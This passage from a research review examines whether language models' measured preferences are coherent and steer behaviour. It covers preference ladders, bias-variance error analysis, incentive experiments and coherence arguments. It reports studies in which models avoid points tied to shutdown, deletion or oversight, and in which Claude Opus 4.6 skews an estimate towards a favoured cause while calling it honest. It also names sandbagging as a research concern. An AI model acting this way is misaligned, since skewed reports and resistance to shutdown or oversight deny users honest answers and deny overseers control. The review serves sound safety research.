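Language models also wrote and checked the ladders. Human reviewers marked 35 of the 146 original ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then tested all the ladders. In the first two tests, it had to pick the better of two steps at least 95% of the time and put all seven steps in the right order. In the third, it looked for steps that were ambiguous or changed more than the intended feature. Only 9 ladders clearly passed the third test, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept both groups, so at least 91 of the final 100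 ladders had an inconclusive result.

If GPT-5.5 had approved a ladder that other models rank differently, a dip would show disagreement with GPT-5.5 rather than incoherence. The 97.3% accuracy on direct comparisons is good evidence against this, because it means the tested models mostly accept the same order. The researchers acknowledge a remaining weakness in that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

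### Contested and uncontested values

Coherence varied widely between topics. Without reasoning, the average score was 38% for ladders about personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning, the scores were 39%, 43% and 89%. Ajavi and colleagues argue that general imprecision would spread failures evenly across topics. They argue that models instead reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which contains much more conflict about religion than about saving animals.

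These results come from only a few ladders. Of the 100 ladders, one is about religion, three are about personal freedom and four are about life and species. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on religion from 7% to 10%, which is a change from two to three passing curves out of 30. A badly built religion ladder could produce the same low scores.

Imprecision may also vary by subject, because a change in religious practice may be harder to compare with an economic outcome than a saved species is. Still, reasoning helped least on the two weakest subjects. If the model only needed more time to compare, reasoning should have helped most on the hardest comparisons. The smaller benefit on these subjects fits the imitation explanation better, since reasoning cannot find an agreed answer in text written by people who disagree.

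### Base models and post-training

GLM-4.5 is the only model that Ajavi and colleagues tested both before and after post-training. Strict monotonicity was 10.1% for the base version and 79.5% for the hybrid version without reasoning. In their slides, they call the result "strong support" for the view that a base model is a superposition of many possible personas and that post-training selects one of them.

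But the researchers measured the two versions differently. They counted the hybrid's answers at temperature 0, where the model always gives its most probable letter. Its win rates therefore cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, and ties between neighbouring steps are common. They scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to the letters. If they did not round these probabilities, exact ties would almost never have occurred, so the base model's score would have had to rise at all six steps to pass.

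A model might choose the ladder outcome with probabilities of 0.61, 0.64, 0.66, 0.65, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.75 in both orders. It fails at step 4 if scored by probability, because the value drops from 0.66 to 0.65. But it passes if scored by its most probable answer, because that answer is the ladder outcome at every step, which gives a flat curve.

The base model seems to follow the ladders better than its 10.1% score implies. Its curves had a clear upward trend 87.4% of the time, more often than the hybrid's and second only to Nemotron without reasoning. An appendix attributes the low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but this conflicts with the 87.4% figure, because the trend test counts only upward trends. Small dips in the curves are a more likely cause.

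Post-training may still have made a difference. The ladder step and the comparison outcome predicted the base model's choices less well than those of any of the other 15 configurations. That could simply mean that the base model's probabilities stay closer to 50%, in which case post-training made the model more decisive, as further training did for Llama 3.1 8B in Buchanan and Foster's study.

A fair comparison of a base model with its post-trained version would score both by probability, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does for its models, and would give the base model a few completed examples so that it recognises the format. Few such direct comparisons exist. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3, but it measured accuracy, not preferences. Accuracy rose much more steeply with size in the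 reasoning versions. If preference coherence behaves the same way, a trend across post-trained models is weak evidence of what size alone would do.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues mainly study another kind of consistency, which is whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task. They ask whether future AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by acting as a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all. To measure this, they divide a model's error into two parts:

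Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures average out to the correct result.

On programming tasks, each test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. Each of the invented agents below attempts a two-test task many times.

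| | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Always | Never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | Half the time | Half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Agent C | 90% of the time | 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Agent C is the most reliable and also has the highest error-incoherence, which follows from the definition. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. An agent that improves equally on every test will therefore have a higher error-incoherence. The measure falls only if the remaining failures are concentrated on tests that the agent fails nearly every time.

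For multiple-choice questions, the researchers use a version based on probabilities instead of squared differences, so this shortcut does not apply exactly. They report similar results with the different versions.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The main experiments used models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were MMLU, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench), and questions that test for safe attitudes on matters such as self-preservation. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

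When the researchers sorted questions by how long models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and task. They call this their most robust finding. On a safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it varied so much.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

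*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long attempts may end in more varied answers because of the questions themselves. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support more of them, whoever writes it. Splitting attempts by length also doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, since a model may reason longer when it has got into difficulty.

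### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Results were similar on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models. Meta's Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

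Variance can make up a larger share of a larger model's error even when its answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10 on hard questions, and a large one has 0.06 and 0.05. The large model has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 0.45 instead of 0.25 because bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern on the hardest questions. Their result is therefore compatible with the rise in decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues observed, since in both cases the larger model's repeated answers agree more often.

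Hägele and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

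If that inference is right, the networks aimed at the correct target before they could reach it consistently, so their further gains in consistency reflect competence. But they copied a goal-seeking program that the researchers had chosen, and a language model that answers preference questions may not resemble them.

### Why larger reasoning budgets help

Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may think before it answers. Hägele and colleagues found that larger budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence on GPQA for every model they tested this way except Claude Sonnet 4, and also improved accuracy. The drop in error-incoherence might be surprising if longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors.

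The two results are compatible because they compare different things. When the budget is fixed, long attempts are often the ones that have gone badly, just as people who often see a doctor tend to be less healthy. Raising the budget lets the model reason for longer on any attempt, including those it would otherwise have ended with a mistake. The researchers suggest that models use the extra reasoning to go back and correct errors.

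Averaging the answers from several attempts shows how correction can lower error-incoherence. Averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. With a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, error-incoherence is 0.24/(0.16 + 0.24), or 0.6. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 0.06 and error-incoherence to 0.06/(0.16 + 0.06), or about 0.27. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell with the number of attempts as predicted.

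It is uncertain whether a larger budget works in the same way. The researchers counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" while reasoning, as a sign of self-correction. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and a higher count went with more error-incoherence on MMLU.

The ladder study switched reasoning on for every question, so the change is comparable to raising the budget. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, adding reasoning usually made answers more consistent, except in GLM-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

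### Is a ratio of errors a measure of coherence?

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. He imagines a model with variance 0.001 and bias 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never makes a mistake. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. He also thinks the paper draws too strong a conclusion from mixed results on model size, and notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

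One of the researchers replied that the term had caused "a lot of confusion" and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another defended the measure, arguing that a model whose rare failures are mostly variance is safer than one whose failures are mostly bias, because its bad behaviour will not amount to steadily pursuing a wrong goal. The researchers then revised their blog post to say that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors, not their number or the consistency of successful attempts.

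The defence is reasonable for the paper's question, which is what failures will look like, but it does not make error-incoherence a test for goals. An archer with an unsteady hand who aims at the bullseye has scattered misses, so her error-incoherence is high even though her goal is clear. With practice she misses less, but the share of her error that comes from scatter may rise or fall.

The ladder score and error-incoherence measure largely different things. Error-incoherence compares repeated attempts at one question and requires a correct answer. A choice between ten minutes of happiness and an alligator's life has no correct answer, so the ladder study compares a model's answers across different questions. A model that made the same cyclic choices on every attempt would have no variance but would still fail the ladder test. Ajavi and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, which removed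 most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure.

Mazeika and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so their results mix the two kinds of inconsistency. Researchers could separate them by running the ladders many times at that temperature. Dips that return in every batch of answers would be lasting contradictions in the model's ranking, and the others would be random slips. If the contradictions persisted in large models while the random slips disappeared, size would be making the models more reliable without making their preferences fit together better.

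## Whether a model's measured preferences guide what it does

A goal should affect what a model does, as well as how it answers questions about its preferences. A model that wants giant pandas to survive, for instance, should write a better essay when a good essay would save some pandas. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that measured preferences predict a model's advice and some of its other choices, but have little or no effect on the quality of its work.

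### Offering models the outcomes they rank highly

The most direct test is *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman. They fitted utilities for seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. The utilities covered policy proposals and numbers of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or among animals of a given species. As mentioned earlier, the mean held-out accuracy was 94.4%, so these models had coherent rankings by the usual standard.

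Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. The two prompts were otherwise identical. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, compared each pair in both orders, and the majority decided which entry was better.

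Across 8,400 pairs, entries for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, not counting ties, which is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the high-ranked outcome.

To check that their method could detect a difference in quality, Zhou and Ackerman ran three controls with the same tasks and judging procedure.

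| Difference between the two prompts | Entries whose wins are counted | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| With or without an appeal for more effort | With the appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

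The appeal for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the "world-class" role did so in 10. The appeal also changed the texts in ways that can be measured without the judges. For example, it made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, whereas a high-ranked outcome made them less than two words longer than a low-ranked one did.

The interval does not rule out a small effect, such as a true win rate of 53%, but any such effect is far weaker than the effect of asking the model to try harder.

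### Could the models have goals anyway?

Perhaps the models did not believe that an essay would save anyone. Zhou and Ackerman can reply that harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of competition prompt, did lower the quality of the work. Ackerman adds that when the models reasoned in writing, they rarely expressed suspicion and far more often took the offer at face value. The drop in quality shows that the models noticed the promise, but not that they believed it, because a model may write more hesitantly after reading about a harmful cause whether or not it expects the sponsor to pay.

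Another possibility is that the models were already doing their best for both outcomes. To check this, the researchers compared entries for high-ranked outcomes with entries from the ordinary prompt used in the effort control. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time, whereas entries written after an appeal for effort easily beat those from the same ordinary prompt. This suggests the models could have done better. However, the models may have taken the appeal as a request for a particular kind of text, such as a longer and more elaborate one. If so, the control shows that the judges can detect a difference in quality, but not that the models have a level of effort that a goal could raise.

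The win rate did not rise with the gap in fitted utility, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a prompt that promised nothing. These results count against another possible explanation for the lack of effect, that the promised outcomes were too similar in value because saving any lives is good. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference. Ackerman mentions one exception, that the high-ranked side won more often at the widest utility gaps, but only for policies, and apparently because the models did worse work for policies they ranked low.

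The models therefore seem to do worse work for outcomes that post-training probably taught them to reject, but no better work for outcomes they rank highly. A goal would normally affect their work in both directions. The pattern fits better with the imitation explanation, in which a model acts on a value where its training contained examples of doing so. Developers train assistants to hold back from harmful projects, but they have no reason to train them to translate better when the work would help pandas.

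The remaining reply is that a model's goals affect what it chooses, not how well it works. Developers train assistants to do every permitted task well, which leaves them little room to favour some tasks over others, but they have more freedom in what they recommend or refuse. Zhou and Ackerman accept that preferences might guide behaviour in settings they did not test. They also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

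### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied both the choices models make and the quality of their work. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, and used the choices to rank the recipients.

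In separate conversations, the models advised a user which of two recipients to support. Their advice closely matched their preference rankings, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations with those rankings were between 0.80 and 0.91. The prompts contained no instruction to act on these preferences.

This is weaker evidence for goals than it appears from the numbers, because the two questions are nearly the same. The free-form answers that Mazeika and colleagues collected have the same problem.

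Refusals are more informative because refusing is a different behavior from ranking the recipients. All five models refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. But a politically contentious recipient might both rank low and make a model cautious. Three of the models gave reasons that fit this explanation. They cited neutrality in 27–30% of refusals about the recipients they ranked lowest, but in only 1–2% of refusals about those they ranked highest.

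Slama and colleagues also tested whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages from the BoolQ benchmark and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny. In one of the first two models, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

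The researchers found no significant effect on two sets of longer tasks, in which the models used tools to answer research questions or solve hacking challenges. These tests covered only ten recipients per model, with five attempts per task for each recipient, so they could have missed a small effect. Standardised tests may also reveal little about motivation. Ackerman reports that an appeal for effort did not raise models' scores on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks, which suggests they already perform as well as they can on such tests.

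Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences, or that the preferences may be learned associations that produce consistent rankings but have little influence on behaviour. They think the second interpretation probably explains their results. They did the study because they wanted to know whether models might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, but they stress that they did not measure this directly.

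### Estimates, random picks and persistence

Better evidence for the goal reading comes from cases where a preference affects behaviour it should not affect. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user wanted the most accurate figure but mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

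Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 needed a figure below 40 million to help the good cause. Its estimate fell in steps from 54 million to 36 million, while its reasoning repeatedly described the answer as honest. The user had not asked which cause was better, and the model's preference worked against the instruction to be accurate. A model that used its ranking only to answer questions about what is better would not behave like this. But almost anyone would prefer the good cause, so the experiment does not show whether the model's more unusual preferences have the same effect.

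In another experiment, researchers measured models' preferences by having them rate 100 leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to choose randomly between two of these activities for friends who could not agree on a day out in Los Angeles. The models chose activities they rated highly more often. The correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model chose it was about 0.8 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8.

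A tool that flipped a coin brought all of these correlations close to zero. A tool that gave the exact time did not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini, although the models could also have used the time to settle the choice, for example by whether the last digit was odd or even. This may be because the model can still decide which activity "odd" stands for. If so, these preferences influence choices that the instructions leave to the model, but are not strong enough to make it ignore a coin flip. Some models may also have picked what they thought the friends would enjoy, although the models' own preferences usually explained the picks better.

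Betley and colleagues also measured effort in an exploratory experiment. They told models to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before the model stopped. The number of attempts correlated with the strength of the model's stated preference for a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

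A difference between the tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the null result on writing. The user expects an essay to be good, whereas nobody has told the model how many times to retry a failed payment. The evidence is also weaker, since there were only about 15 recipients per model and chance could plausibly account for the two lower correlations. The researchers excluded outright refusals, but a model reluctant to help with a suspect payment might make a few attempts and then stop. Post-training would again explain that reluctance more easily than it would explain the pursuit of a favourite outcome.

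Wang and colleagues had models perform the tasks they picked. The models tended to pick shorter tasks when the work was tedious, and to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers argue that training objectives do not explain many of these preferences, including the one for less work. The results are evidence that models have dispositions that guide what they do when given a choice, but not that they would make an effort to get that choice.

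### Points against shutdown, deletion and oversight

Self-preservation is a natural place to look for goals, since a system can't pursue any once it is shut down. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Luhan Mikaelson, Derek Shiller and Hayley Clatterbuck had models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt told them to maximise their points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, which was either shutdown, deletion, human oversight, loss of capabilities or reduced computing power. In a sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers varied the intensity of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level.

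A model that weighs points against deletion should choose 3 when the risk is low and switch at some higher risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to avoid 3 when the chance of deletion reached 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at the smallest risk of deletion, but largely ignored the other penalties.

The paper gives the share of coherent cases among its 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward as 10.4% in the abstract but 8.3% in the introduction. The detailed results support 10.4%, or five cases. Behaviour changed gradually in one of these and switched sharply in the other four. The 8.3% figure counts only the sharp switches.

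The 10.4% figure may be too low, because a case qualifies only if the model's choices never reverse direction as the intensity rises. With 50 answers per level, chance can cause a small reversal. The researchers classify another 17 cases as weak, but in 11 of them the share of answers going to the main option varied by more than 70 percentage points between intensities. In one of these 11, GPT-4o's choices about deletion, the share ranged from 0% to 100%.

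Cases without any trade-off are also hard to interpret. A model that chooses 3 regardless of the penalty is following the instruction to maximise its points, so it may have a preference that the instruction overrides. The researchers also could not carry out the penalties, so these are choices about hypothetical outcomes, like those between horses and kayaks.

Mikaelson and colleagues considered whether models avoid shutdown only to keep scoring. If so, the effect should disappear when models are told that the current round is the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, switching away from 3 at an intensity of about 3.8 instead of 7.3. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the strategic explanation. But the smaller sample could explain the loss of significance,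 since this version had only 10 answers per level and the estimated effect fell only from −0.20 to −0.16.

These reactions look more like separate responses to particular threats than the result of a single preference ranking. They also did not clearly strengthen in newer models. GPT-4o responded significantly to all six scenarios, and GPT-5 to four.

### Rankings that change with the situation

A ranking can guide action reliably only if it stays much the same from one situation to the next. *Alignment Revisited*, the 2025 study that compared general principles with decisions in detailed scenarios, found that small changes to a prompt often reversed a model's preferred option. This would be a problem for the goal reading, but some of the scenarios changed the identity assigned to the model as well as the context. The blogger Nottingham objects to prompts that tell the model it is an attractive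 man called Peter with an income of $80,000. A model that answers as Peter is not necessarily contradicting a principle it endorsed as an assistant.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models' preferences in questionnaires with their preferences in strategic games, without telling the models which preferences to have. In people, answers to such questionnaires correlate with behaviour in strategic settings. The models put more weight on their partner's payoff in the questionnaires than in the games. The weight on the environment was also high for every model in the questionnaires and much lower in the games. Both settings involve choices, so the idea that goals appear in models' choices but not in the quality of their work cannot explain this gap.

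Researchers can also infer preferences from a model's decisions instead of a questionnaire. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then calculate which costs would best explain its decisions. Measuring beliefs separately makes researchers less likely to mistake a wrong forecast for an unusual preference.

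### Separating goal-directedness from ability

Poor work can result from a lack of ability or from a failure to use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a score for goal-directedness (GD), which measures how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

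E[R] is the model's average score on a task, E[R₀] is the average score of random actions, and E[R*] is the best average score possible with the model's level of ability. The measure equals 1 when a model makes full use of its ability, even if that ability is poor, and 0 when it does no better than random actions.

E[R*] is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks, with tasks that divide into smaller ones. In one task, a model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Its measurements are imprecise, but it can repeat them and take an average. The researchers first had each model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. E[R*] is the average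 height of the simulated towers.

With four blocks, random choice gives an average tower of 15.0 centimetres, and perfect knowledge gives 17.0. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 on average, but actually reaches only 16.2:

GD = (16.2 − 15.0) / (16.8 − 15.0) ≈ 0.67

A second model whose tower also reaches 16.2, but that measures too poorly to build a taller one, would score 1 because, unlike the first model, it uses all of its ability.

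In another task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The subtasks were to list possible arrangements, calculate their heights and pick the best one. A third task added the construction work, with occasional random moves and distracting passages from Wikipedia. A fourth combined everything.

Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. GPT-4o built a given arrangement almost perfectly but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement, which lowered its score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score seems to reflect a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go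 for it" helped, but it still fell short of its full ability.

The formula removes the effect of ability, which the coherence measures in earlier sections cannot do. Everitt and colleagues also found no strong relationship between the models' ability and their goal-directedness. But their method assumes that the subtasks cover all the necessary abilities. A model could be good at measuring and building but bad at combining the two, although the records suggest that the models nearly always had the right approach.

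The more important limitation for judging whether models have their own goals is that the prompt assigns the goal. A model could score 1 by pursuing whatever goal it is given, without caring about any outcome. It could also score low because another aim interferes, such as a trained tendency to keep answers short.

### Applying the measure to a model's own ranking

Researchers could adapt this method to test whether a model pursues the outcomes it ranks highly. They would fit its utilities in the usual way and measure its abilities on the subtasks without promising anything. The model would then do the full task many times, with success tied to a high-ranked outcome in some attempts and a low-ranked one in others. Ability and random performance are the same in both cases, so the difference in goal-directedness is:

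GD(high) − GD(low) = (E[R high] − E[R low]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

If the model in the example built towers of 16.5 centimetres for the high-ranked outcome and 16.2 for the low-ranked one, the difference would be 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17. A third set of attempts with no promised outcome would show whether promising the high-ranked outcome increases the model's effort or promising the low-ranked one reduces it.

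The comparison would be most useful across models of different sizes, because only firmer goals, of the earlier explanations, clearly predict that this difference will grow with size. Dividing the difference by the range each model can reach keeps a model from looking more motivated just because it is better at building with blocks. The tasks would also have to be hard enough to challenge the largest models, which could otherwise reach the maximum whatever outcome they were promised.

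Unlike the essay competition, this test needs no judges, because a computer can count measurements and heights. But the model would still be working on an assigned task. A stricter test would give it tools that could bring about several outcomes and let it decide whether to use them. The bitcoin experiment had a similar condition, in which models chose who to send the money to. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro persisted longest in that condition, even longer than when the user named a recipient they tended to choose. Being free to choose therefore seems to have made them more persistent, although the user still told them to send the money to someone.

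### Changing a preference inside the model

None of these experiments changes a model's ranking and then checks whether its behaviour changes too. Slama and colleagues note that their correlations do not show that preferences cause the behaviour, and they suggest steering vectors as one way to test whether they do. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to a model's activations as it runs. They could make one for preferences by averaging the model's activations for outcomes it ranks high and subtracting the average for outcomes it ranks low. The probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained to predict utilities could also supply a steering vector.

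Suppose researchers add this pattern whenever a model reads about giant pandas. They would first check that the model picks pandas more often in forced choices. Then, with the prompts unchanged, they would test whether it more often recommends panda charities and retries failed payments to them, or writes better essays for them. They would use a random pattern of the same strength as a control, because any large disturbance can change how a model writes.

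If only the forced choices and the advice changed, the pattern would probably represent a judgment about what is good, which the model uses to answer questions. If the model's persistence and the quality of its work also changed, the same internal state would be driving both the ranking and the action, as the goal reading requires. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with the model in different roles, because a ranking may belong to a role rather than to the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studies preferences that depend on the role.

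A simpler version of the experiment would compare a model before and after retraining. Mazeika and colleagues have already trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same choices as a simulated citizens' assembly. Researchers could give both models the same failing payment tool, with recipients that retraining had moved up or down in the model's ranking, and count how often each model retries the payment.

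## What the trend adds to the argument from coherence to goal-directedness

The idea that coherence leads to goals is older than any experiment on language models. For almost twenty years, some writers on AI safety have argued that a sufficiently capable system will have coherent preferences and will therefore pursue goals. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capable systems avoid choices that others can exploit.
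2. Avoiding all such choices requires coherent preferences.
3. A system with coherent preferences acts as if it maximizes a utility function.
4. A system that acts this way pursues goals.

If the argument works, growing coherence in language models could be an early sign of goal-directed machines. The step from coherent preferences to a utility function is a mathematical theorem, so critics have focused on the argument's other three steps.

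### Where the argument comes from

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) traces the central claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that an agent can avoid exploitation only if a utility function represents its preferences. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) gives a longer and less technical version of the argument.

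In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, when refusing every trade would have left her with 8 apples and 1 orange. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because another strategy would have left her with more of one fruit and no less of the other. No fixed exchange rate explains her trades, since she gave 4 apples for each orange she got and accepted only 2 or 3 for each one she traded away.

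A second example extends the argument to gambles. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first preference requires

U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million)

and the second requires 0.45 × U($5 million) > 0.5 × U($1 million), which is the same inequality reversed. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and a dealer can profit from it. He tells a player that a coin toss will decide whether she gets nothing or gets the prize behind a switch, which he has set to the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to move the switch to the 90% gamble. If the coin lands in her favour, she pays another penny to move it back.

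Yudkowsky cautions that the numbers describe outward behaviour and need not exist in anyone's head. He says perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a much more powerful machine would still look coherent to people because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. He describes his examples as intuitive arguments that coherence theorems ought to exist, not as theorems. The examples also assume that Alice wants fruit and the player wants money, so coherence limits how they can trade but doesn't explain why they want anything.

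### Do capable systems avoid exploitation?

The case for expecting this is that developers work hard to make systems capable and keep the versions that perform best. A system that gives away money for nothing performs badly, so development should remove that habit.

Another philosopher, Adam Bales, examines this reasoning in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we could predict the behaviour of a system that maximized expected utility.

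The research group AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) why a system might stay exploitable. On this account, a system will correct an inconsistency only if it can detect it and change its own preferences. It must also face a realistic chance of a loss large enough to matter, and the loss has to motivate it to become coherent. Someone with cyclic preferences among three rare stamps could lose a fortune in theory, but she may never meet a dealer who offers all three.

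Capable systems will probably avoid the losses they actually face, but the argument from coherence to goal-directedness requires them to avoid every possible loss, which is a much stronger claim.

### Does avoiding exploitation require coherent preferences?

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both become half as likely. The Allais choices violate this axiom. The fourth, continuity, requires that a high enough chance of something better can outweigh a small enough risk of something worse.

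Thornley points out that this theorem doesn't mention exploitation. He checked the other results that writers on AI safety cite and found similar gaps. Dutch book arguments, which concern guaranteed losses, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Money-pump arguments could fill the gap, and the book *Money-Pump Arguments* offers one for each axiom. Thornley mainly objects to the one for completeness. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

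A dealer can try to exploit the gap. She owns the egg and, having no preference, may swap it for the album. He then offers to trade her the egg minus a dollar for the album. She may accept that too, which would leave her a dollar worse off than when she started. But she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This policy never requires her to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer the reduced egg to the album.

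Thornley argues that the policy blocks every money pump for completeness, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. He also says that the book's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

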